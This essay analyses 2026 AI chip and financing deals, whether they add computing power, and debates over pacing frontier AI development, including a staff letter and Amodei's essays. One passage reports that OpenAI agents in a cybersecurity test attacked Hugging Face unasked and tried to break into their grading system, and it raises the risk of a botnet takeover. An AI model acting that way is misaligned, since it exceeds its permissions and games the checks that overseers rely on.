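Critics of the race mostly agree that more compute means faster progress, but they object that safety research doesn't speed up by the same amount. Researchers have to study a model, find out how it fails, try a remedy and check that the remedy still works in new situations. Some of these steps take months no matter how many chips a company owns.

Suppose a safety team needs six months to understand a model, and its company releases a more capable one every three months. The team is always two models behind. If extra compute cuts the gap between releases to six weeks, the team falls four models behind, even though it works just as fast. Micah Carroll of OpenAI described a similar worry in July 2026. At the current pace, he expected new models every couple of weeks to significantly raise the consequences of misuse and of misalignment, where a model's behaviour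 departs from what its developers intend. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes pointed out that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

AI also helps safety researchers, so the six months in this example could shrink. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind because he thinks AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster that six extra months might now decide how things turn out. If so, a delay now could be worth far more than one a few years ago.

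Critics also argue that no company can slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down, but a developer that slows while its rivals keep going loses customers and influence, and one that keeps going while its rivals slow can take the lead. They all race because each does better by racing, whatever its rivals do.

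Large compute orders can make this worse. Because data centres take so long to build, a developer that sees a rival order several gigawatts has to decide on its own order long before it knows what the rival's chips will produce. Suppliers are under similar pressure. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was putting a massive amount of its balance sheet behind its customers and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit". He was talking about finance, but critics worry about this kind of matching.

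Once companies have committed money, they face added pressure to use the capacity. Anthropic must pay for much of its capacity even if it leaves the chips idle, and better models bring in revenue, so a long delay would be very expensive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's leaders, argues that emerging technologies develop in whatever direction the money lies, and that a race for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

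Some of the sharpest warnings come from current and former employees of the companies. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team, said companies were underinvesting in safety. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement from Jakub Pachocki, who is still OpenAI's chief scientist, saying he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

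These people are talking about advanced AI, and Coxon is talking about systems well beyond AGI. They object to the speed of the race without singling out any chip deal. Anyone using their objection to argue against the partnerships must therefore also show that the deals make the race faster than it would otherwise be.

### The deals change the pace little

The deals may matter less than both their supporters and their critics believe, for several reasons. One is that the physical supply of components is limited. While high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, a new contract moves accelerators from one buyer to another without increasing the total. The same applies when advanced packaging or electricity is the bottleneck. This argument is weaker over several years, because suppliers can expand.

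Circular financing, such as Broadcom's loan to Anthropic, could also fail. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that he saw "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies" earning enough to support all the financing. If they don't, many of the announced gigawatts of capacity may never be built.

Leitao and Goldberg discuss only investment risk and make no claim about AGI. Even if their concern is justified, the deals could still affect AI progress. A data centre paid for with circular finance computes as fast as any other, as long as someone pays the bills. The deals could be a bad investment and still produce a large amount of compute, or they could end in a crash that slows AI development for years.

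Yann LeCun thinks scaling up language models will not lead to AGI, which he usually calls human-level AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, for work on neural networks, and was later Meta's chief AI scientist. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed building systems that learn how the world works by observing it and plan by predicting the results of their actions. He thinks a system trained mainly to predict text lacks much of this ability.

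One of LeCun's arguments is that errors compound as a language model writes an answer piece by piece. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 37% for 1,000 pieces and less than 1% for 5,000. The argument holds only if the model cannot correct its mistakes, and the gains from longer computation that Bengio and colleagues describe suggest that current models often can.

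If LeCun is right, the partnerships would not bring AGI much closer by enlarging today's language models. They could still bring better chatbots and programming tools sooner, and more compute might help whatever approach comes next.

### The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures, a number that later passed 1,300.

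The signatories start from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do the research, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then want more time to address the risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

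The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers a letter whose signatories want governments to be able to slow development later if they need to. The article points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter does not mention compute or the contracts for it.

US officials had already shown that they could hold back individual models. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. The letter's request is broader because it concerns the pace of all frontier development, including companies' internal research before any release.

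OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories include many senior people, among them Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Several of their employers were placing very large chip orders at the time. One count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind lab. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously absent.

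The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter is only a call for preparation.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the letter is too mild. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that better security and oversight could contain machines that keep improving their own intelligence.

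AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified level of capability. Under this definition, a developer could keep buying chips and still be pacing, as long as it delayed systems above that level. The paper suggests that it might be good to start with rules inside the United States.

### Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier"

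Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September 2026, arguing that companies should slow down now. The first of his two reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their more capable successors. He thinks this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer.

Amodei's other reason is an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

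He thinks earlier calls for a pause, such as the one in 2023, made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the behaviours that researchers need to understand. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

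Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
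3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Under the first step, evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One possible agreement is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he considers barely achievable.

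Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead over China, partly through controls on chip exports. He therefore treats a lead in compute as giving democratic countries room to be careful.

### How people responded

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but feared its competitors would not coordinate.

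The governments whose cooperation Amodei needs were less welcoming. US president Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI, wins. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, bases a related objection on a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each country's choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan tries to prevent this partly by restricting the follower's chips. But in the model, the follower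 stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a smaller chip supply does not have that effect. On this reasoning, sharing with China evidence of dangerous incidents could do more than export controls to prevent a sprint.

Other critics distrust Amodei himself. Karpf allows that his concern may be genuine but objects that he proposed slowing the race when his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules would protect large companies from new competitors. The article also questions the independence of the evaluators, since Anthropic has hired one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for $1 billion over five years. Amodei's plan depends on rivals agreeing to limit progress, so the worry about competition would remain even if his motives were good.

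Infobae raised a more practical problem in September: the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was letting outsiders watch, and slowing down depended on others.

Anthropic has since slowed somewhat on its own. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They cover risk assessments, government-backed testing and audits, independent evaluators, safety standards that rise with capability, and a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) links the timing to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January, which could make legislation more likely.

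Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security measures are still inadequate then. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and the company released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The delay shows that a company can slow down a little on its own, though six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

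### The charge that supporters of pacing keep buying compute

Outlook India points out that major AI companies have kept investing heavily in more capable systems while their leaders call for pacing. The dates of the deals support this. OpenAI's Ohio campus deal came the month after it endorsed the staff letter, and Anthropic's $63 billion chip financing came six weeks after Amodei's September essay.

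Neither Amodei nor Altman appears to have answered this charge directly, but their stated positions suggest a reply. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so it is compatible with owning more chips. He also says Anthropic has always tried to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, which requires enough compute to compete. Altman doubts that his rivals will coordinate, and if they won't, a developer that stops ordering chips falls behind without slowing the race much.

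Some policy groups openly support both building and pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America, and that the US government work with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress and ways to verify compliance. In this approach, the extra compute keeps America competitive, and the guidelines and verification methods make a later slowdown possible.

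The reply is reasonable, but it does not resolve the problem of incentives. Most of Anthropic's compute spending presumably goes to research and training, including some safety research, so demand from existing users cannot be the main reason for the purchases. Long contracts also make a future slowdown more expensive. In his September essay, Amodei considers limits on the inputs to AI development, presumably including compute, but he concedes that companies might find ways around them.

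Amodei also used to face the opposite pressure. He and Patel discussed in their interview whether Anthropic was buying too little compute for a company that believed AGI was close.

### Where the views disagree

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress. Disagreements about the partnerships are also about how much of that progress the deals cause and who should control it.

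| Point of disagreement | More compute brings benefits sooner | Safety falls behind | The deals change little | Pace should be set jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the deals speed up AI progress? | Yes | Yes, partly by making rivals match them | Little, because of physical limits, fragile finance or the wrong technical approach | Compute drives progress, but AI-automated research is the main concern |
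| Does scaling current AI lead to AGI? | The deal announcements promise advanced AI without mentioning AGI | Many critics expect AGI or systems beyond it | LeCun says no; Leitao and Goldberg discuss only investment risk | The staff letter and Amodei's essay warn of systems that people cannot control |
| Can safety work keep up? | The deal announcements don't discuss it | No, because some of it needs calendar time | Less urgent if progress is slow | Possibly, if developers gain time and use it well |
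| Who should set the pace? | Developers and suppliers, through what they build | Not companies racing for revenue | Supply, finance and scientific discovery will set it | Governments and companies together, with outside checks |
| What should happen to new compute orders? | They should go ahead | They deserve suspicion because they add pressure to race | Investors should examine who bears the losses | They can continue, though some agreements might limit inputs |

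## Whether the deals create more computing power or only decide who gets it

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in the following year. Demand was high enough to double it, but Nvidia could not get enough components. During Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in late January 2028. When supply is this limited, a developer can receive every chip in a huge contract without adding to the world's total, because other buyers get fewer.

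### Three tests for additional compute

Additional compute is compute that exists because of a deal and would not have existed, or not so soon, without it. Nobody can rerun 2026 without the deals, but three questions help to judge what they added:

1. Did the supplier expand because of the contract?
2. Would another buyer have taken the same chips?
3. Did the deal remove the constraint that was binding at the time?

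A contract adds capacity only if the supplier would not have expanded without it. If a memory maker had already decided to build a factory because prices were high, a later contract for the factory's output reserves memory without increasing the supply. A contract is more likely to cause expansion when the supplier fears having idle equipment in a few years and the buyer takes on some of that risk.

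The further ahead of production a buyer commits, the less likely it is that another buyer would have stepped in. Many companies will buy an accelerator that is ready today, but far fewer will pay now for a production line that opens in 2029.

Relieving one shortage may only expose the next, as when memory replaced packaging as the main limit. Even finished accelerators add no computing power while they are stored in a warehouse for lack of a grid connection.

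### An example with fixed supply

Suppose manufacturers can deliver a fixed 10 gigawatts of accelerators a year. Developer A expects to get 2 gigawatts, its largest rival B expects 3, and everyone else shares the other 5. A then signs a contract for 2 more gigawatts.

| Case | Developer A | Rival B | Everyone else | Total | Largest single buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 2 GW | 3 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | 3 GW |
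| A's extra chips come from smaller buyers | 4 GW | 3 GW | 3 GW | 10 GW | 4 GW |
| A's extra chips come from B | 4 GW | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | 4 GW |

The contract doubles A's share of the world's compute from 20% to 40% without increasing the total. That can still advance the frontier, because a developer trains its largest model on chips that it controls and can link together. Ten companies with a gigawatt of chips each cannot normally pool them for one training run.

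Suppose each developer uses a quarter of its new chips for its largest run, which lasts three months. At the earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁸ operations per gigawatt per year, the largest run in the world without the contract would be B's, at about 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The contract lets A do a run of 7.5 × 10²⁷, which is a third larger, although the world has no more chips. This calculation doesn't measure how much better the resulting model would be.

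The contract could also shrink the largest fleet. If A had 1 gigawatt and B had 4, moving 2 gigawatts from B to A would leave them with 3 and 2. So a deal that only reallocates chips speeds up frontier progress when it concentrates them, but may slow it when it spreads them out. OpenAI and Anthropic are already among the biggest users of compute, so their deals mostly concentrate it. A deal for a young company such as Thinking Machines spreads it out, unless the chips would have gone to even smaller buyers.

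### How fast the world's stock of chips is growing

The supply of computing power is fixed only in the short run. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, doubling roughly every seven months, through both more chips and faster ones. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of the total, so whoever gets the largest share of one year's production soon has a large share of all AI compute.

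The world's stock of computing power was already growing very fast before chip companies began making deals directly with developers in late 2025, so the trend alone cannot show that the deals add anything. But growth might have slowed without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may come to limit compute. A deal that relieved one of these limits could add compute by keeping the stock growing at its old rate, even though growth would not accelerate.

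### Memory

Memory was the scarcest component in late 2026. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026) reports that Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" in August and expected prices to rise further the next year. By September, Micron had contracts for more than 75% of its output for the following year, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

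Nvidia responded by committing to buy memory years in advance. Its supply commitments, which cover components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in July. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) attributes most of the increase to memory, including a pact with SK Hynix. By 25 October the commitments had reached $390 billion, and ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia again gave multi-year memory purchases as the main reason.

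These promises are the largest piece of evidence that coordination expands supply, but their timing weakens that evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) lists the amounts due by fiscal year: $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion the following year, $92 billion the year after that and $26 billion later. About 70% is due by January 2028. A memory factory takes years to build and equip, so most of that money must buy output from lines that already existed or were under construction when Nvidia signed. The remaining $118 billion is more likely to support new lines.

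The commitments are also measured in dollars, and memory has become much more expensive. Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'* links the surge in Nvidia's commitments partly to that increase. If the price of a memory stack doubles, so does the dollar value of a commitment to buy the same number of stacks.

Long contracts can still cause expansion. Memory makers have often started building factories during a boom and opened them during a slump, so a customer that promises to buy for several years removes some of the risk. But prices this high would tempt all three HBM makers to expand anyway. They can also convert production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which gives AI companies memory that phone and personal computer makers would otherwise have bought.

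Until early 2028, the memory contracts mainly determine which accelerators get memory. After that, they probably add some supply, though part of the increase is due to high prices.

Reports also differ on Nvidia's total future commitments. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) gives $518 billion, the largest part of which is the $390 billion in supply commitments. Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion, the sum of those supply commitments, $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies and the $118 billion Nvidia could owe under its guarantees. The $518 billion figure is better because Nvidia may never pay the guarantees, so they should not count as spending.

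### Packaging and substrates

Each accelerator package sits on a substrate, a layer that connects its chips to the circuit board below. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* describes substrates as one of the most critical bottlenecks in the supply chain, because only a few companies make them and each generation of accelerators needs larger ones.

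Here Nvidia has paid directly for expansion. In October and November 2026 it announced agreements with substrate makers, packaging companies and a testing company:

| Supplier | What it does | Planned expansion for Nvidia | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinsus | Substrates | More than 3.5 times current dedicated capacity | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | Contribute to a 2.5-fold increase | Over three years from October 2026 |
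| Amkor | Packaging | Capacity for interposers, the wired silicon layers, up more than 300% | End of 2028 |
| SPIL | Packaging | New production lines | Mid-2029 |
| KYEC | Testing | Contributes to a doubling of capacity | 2027 |

Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) reports that Nvidia is putting billions of dollars into the SPIL lines. Nvidia's two agreements with Amkor total nearly $3 billion and include prepayments. According to 3D InCites (2026), the earlier agreement, signed in July, was worth $1.5 billion and helps Amkor expand in the United States.

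This is the strongest example of a partnership expanding supply, because the customer pays before the capacity exists and the plans include locations and opening dates. Few other companies could have made such large advance payments to so many suppliers at once.

The same contracts also reserve capacity for Nvidia, which now has agreements with three of the five largest substrate makers. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain* (2026) reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics will at first supply Nvidia from its existing operations, with upgrades and new factories to follow. By 2028, Nvidia's orders should take up a significant portion of the company's substrate capacity. Without the deal, the substrates from existing lines would have gone to another buyer, possibly another chip designer, and those from the new factories would not have been made so soon.

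Accelerator supply will grow more slowly than substrate capacity, partly because newer GPUs combine more chips in each package. Fubon Research, cited by Tom's Hardware, expects Nvidia to supply about 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up about 51% from 8.2 million in 2026. The planned increase in substrate capacity is far larger, but the new capacity will be of little use unless memory supply also grows.

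### Foundry capacity

In November, Kress was still working to increase the supply of silicon wafers, substrates and packaging, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. There is less evidence that partnerships have expanded capacity at this stage. Trend gives capacity targets for several of Nvidia's November agreements, but it describes the TSMC agreement as cooperation on manufacturing technologies for Nvidia's next platforms.

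TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so a wafer that Nvidia doesn't take can go to Broadcom or AMD. OpenAI's order for Broadcom accelerators and Anthropic's leases of Google TPUs therefore have more effect on whose chips TSMC makes than on how many wafers it processes. Large orders may encourage TSMC to build more factories, but it sees strong demand from the whole industry and doesn't need any one developer's contract to justify them. For the next year or two, the safest assumption is that these deals only decide who gets the wafers.

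### Power and buildings

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive as of August, said that customers often have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead. He said Nvidia now works with power and property companies as well as memory suppliers. Growth can be fast where sites are ready. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

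A partnership may not help where the grid is not ready. In October, Microsoft dropped a site that Nscale was planning in Britain after the site's grid connection was delayed to the 2030s. *Nvidia может поручиться за долги строителя дата-центра Anthropic на десятки миллиардов долларов*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports that in August Nscale was running about 25,000 modern accelerators and planned to deploy almost 500,000. A better credit rating might speed up construction, but it would not by itself move a project up the queue for a grid connection.

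The Fermi case is more complicated. In August, the data-centre developer Fermi made a preliminary agreement to lease up to 650 megawatts to the cloud company TensorWave at a campus near Amarillo, Texas. AMD was going to provide credit support. The companies missed the deadline for completing the deal, and Fermi ended it, as ServerNews (2026) reports. That looks like 650 megawatts lost, but both companies soon found other partners:

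- TensorWave signed a six-year contract to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators at several other data centres. The first are due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.
- Fermi reached an agreement with an unnamed large cloud company for 600 megawatts at the Texas campus. The customer promised $200 million in advance, partly to bring power to the site, although the companies had not yet signed a lease.

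The failed lease shows that an announced deal can disappear within months and be replaced by others. The site and the cloud company each found another customer, so the original agreement would probably have added much less than 650 megawatts. The new customer's $200 million may add more, because some of it pays for the power connection the site needs. TensorWave's 457 megawatts are part of OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD, so adding them to that agreement's 6 gigawatts would count them twice.

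Partnerships can add data centres when a lack of financing is the main obstacle to building them. The Ohio campus is the largest example, because SB Energy's financing depends heavily on Nvidia's guarantee and the project includes new power plants. If the campus opens in 2028 as planned, much of its capacity can reasonably be counted as additional. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that start in fiscal 2028 or 2029, and it expects to pass them on to other companies, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). It is committing to sites before they have a final tenant, a risk few landlords or lenders would take alone.

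### Credit

Frontier developers have customers but lack the long financial records that lenders want. Kress said in August that they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them. In addition to the Ohio guarantees, it was providing credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity at a frontier developer other than OpenAI.

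Nvidia promises neoclouds that it will pay for part of a data centre's capacity, which gives lenders a minimum revenue to count on. In return, Nvidia receives part of the rent above that minimum. Some of the $32 billion in commitments under such agreements will shrink or lapse if the neoclouds fail to raise the rest of the money and install the equipment in time.

This support makes it easier to build, but Nvidia's own defence of it suggests that many of the chips would have sold anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Kress told investors the risk was small because the equipment is "fungible and durable", meaning that Nvidia can find other uses for it if a partner changes its plans. In November, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, she also expected Nvidia's performance to remain strong despite new export controls on China, because demand was so far above supply. The more customers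 there are waiting for chips, the less risk the guarantees carry for Nvidia and the fewer additional chips they create.

Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan with six investment firms has so far added no computing power. Nvidia now expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so the full sum would buy equipment for about 12 gigawatts. A *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times describes the memorandum as a few pages long, with no obligation on the firms to raise any money. By mid-November the firms had not invested any money, and nobody involved expected to complete a first deal before 2027.

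The main dispute was over how much of the risk Nvidia would take. Huang had said that Nvidia's credit support would cover at most 25% of a project's cost. Broadcom had backed about 85% of Anthropic's first chip financing and a little under three quarters of its second. Both financings went ahead, while Nvidia's programme had yet to produce a deal. This suggests that lenders want a supplier to take most of the risk, and that credit support on Broadcom's scale removes an obstacle for Anthropic. That support adds to the world's total of accelerators only if Google or another buyer would not have used the same wafers and memory.

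Since early August, just as developers needed more money, lenders have grown more sceptical of AI borrowers with low credit ratings and have asked for larger guarantees. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by more than 30% in October. Kress said in November that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future guarantees. Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, warned that many neoclouds would lose access to capital if Nvidia stopped acting as guarantor. Rowan has an interest in saying this because Apollo would benefit from stronger guarantees, but no deal has been completed, which supports his warning.

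Data centers have also become more expensive to equip. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at $60 billion, twice what he said it had cost five years earlier. Epoch AI's estimate is about $30 billion. At Huang's figure, the same amount of credit pays for half as many gigawatts as at Epoch AI's. Newer chips do much more computing per gigawatt, so the loss in computing power is smaller than the loss in gigawatts.

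### How much the supported orders may add

We can roughly estimate from Nvidia's August figures how many chips other buyers would have taken. With the company's fiscal 2027 revenue set at 100, customers' forecasts implied demand of 200 for the following year, and Nvidia expected to supply 170. Kress said that roughly a quarter of the business, or about 42.5, would come from AI labs for which Nvidia expected to use its own balance sheet.

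If the supported labs bought nothing, other customers would want 157.5, which is 12.5 less than Nvidia could supply, so about 7% of its output would have no buyer. Those customers would take about 30 of the 42.5 meant for the labs, or seven in ten of those chips. The other three in ten would sell only if the labs ordered them.

This estimate is only an illustration. The labs may have asked for much more than Nvidia planned to give them, so that fewer other customers are waiting and the support matters more. But the labs could also buy some chips without Nvidia's help, and a lower price would attract other buyers, so the support could matter less. The estimate also covers only one year, when existing factories determine most of the supply.

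A change in Nvidia's forecast gives some idea of how much supply can grow at short notice. Between August and November, the company raised its expected growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, because demand was stronger and it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. Nvidia should earn about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, so the extra five percentage points are worth about $21 billion, or half a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment, though price increases due early next year could account for part of that. The revision is small, since the whole fiscal 2028 forecast is about 18.5 gigawatts on the same basis. However, much of the new substrate and packaging capacity will not open until 2028 or 2029, too late to affect that forecast.

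## What designing chips and models together adds

A developer that can't get more chips or electricity can try to get more work out of what it has. This is easier when the same engineers know both the chip and the models it will run.

### How joint engineering raises output

Accelerators rarely reach their rated speed, because they often wait for data from memory or from other chips. The share of rated speed they reach is called utilisation. Designers who know how a model uses its data can keep that data close to the circuits that need it. When a model runs across many chips, faster links between them shorten the waits. A poorly written kernel, a small program that runs one kind of calculation on the chip, can also leave much of the chip idle.

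Shorter numbers also help. Circuits for 4-bit numbers are smaller than circuits for 8-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes half as much memory. But four bits can represent only 16 values, so developers have to check that rounding hasn't made the model's answers worse.

Another method is to use different hardware for the two stages of inference. The system first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). Amazon's *AWS and Cerebras collaboration aims to set a new standard* explains that prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode needs less arithmetic but very fast memory. A chip that suits one stage may therefore be partly idle during the other.

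### An example with one rack

Gains from number formats and utilisation multiply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* rates a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Nvidia GPUs of the generation before Rubin, at 0.36 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ with 4-bit numbers. Suppose a developer switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and also uses better kernels to raise utilisation from 30% to 40%, both assumed figures. The switch roughly triples the rated speed and the higher utilisation adds a third, so the rack does about four times as many operations per second.

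| | Rated speed | Utilisation | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.36 × 10¹⁸ | 30% | 0.11 × 10¹⁸ |
| After | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 40% | 0.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gain | 3.1 times | 1.33 times | 4.1 times |

The rack's power limit is unchanged, so the same electricity supply now supports about four times as much useful arithmetic. Few real workloads would gain that much. If a fifth of the original running time goes to steps that the new format doesn't speed up, the total gain falls to 2.9 times. In decode, memory usually limits the speed, so halving the size of the numbers can at most double it. The developer also needs no partnership for any of this, since Nvidia sells the same rack to other customers.

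### Trends in performance per dollar and per watt

Chips were improving quickly long before the current deals. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and Epoch AI has found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips rises by about 40% a year. A partnership speeds up hardware progress only if it produces better chips than the industry would have made without it.

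The gain from one chip generation to the next depends on how it is measured. From the GB300 to Rubin, rated speed per watt of chip power rose 2.1 times with 8-bit numbers but only 1.4 times with 4-bit numbers. Output in actual use can rise by more, because memory, links and software improve too. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) credit a Vera Rubin rack with 5.4 times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack, the model before the GB300.

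### OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) unveiled their first joint accelerator, Jalapeño, in June. OpenAI did the core design, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplied the networking, and the manufacturer Celestica helped with boards and racks.

In August, OpenAI published *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). It tested Jalapeño with three open models on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark for serving requests, and compared the results with those of Nvidia's chips.

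| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's work per watt | Nvidia's response time, relative to Jalapeño | Jalapeño's work per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
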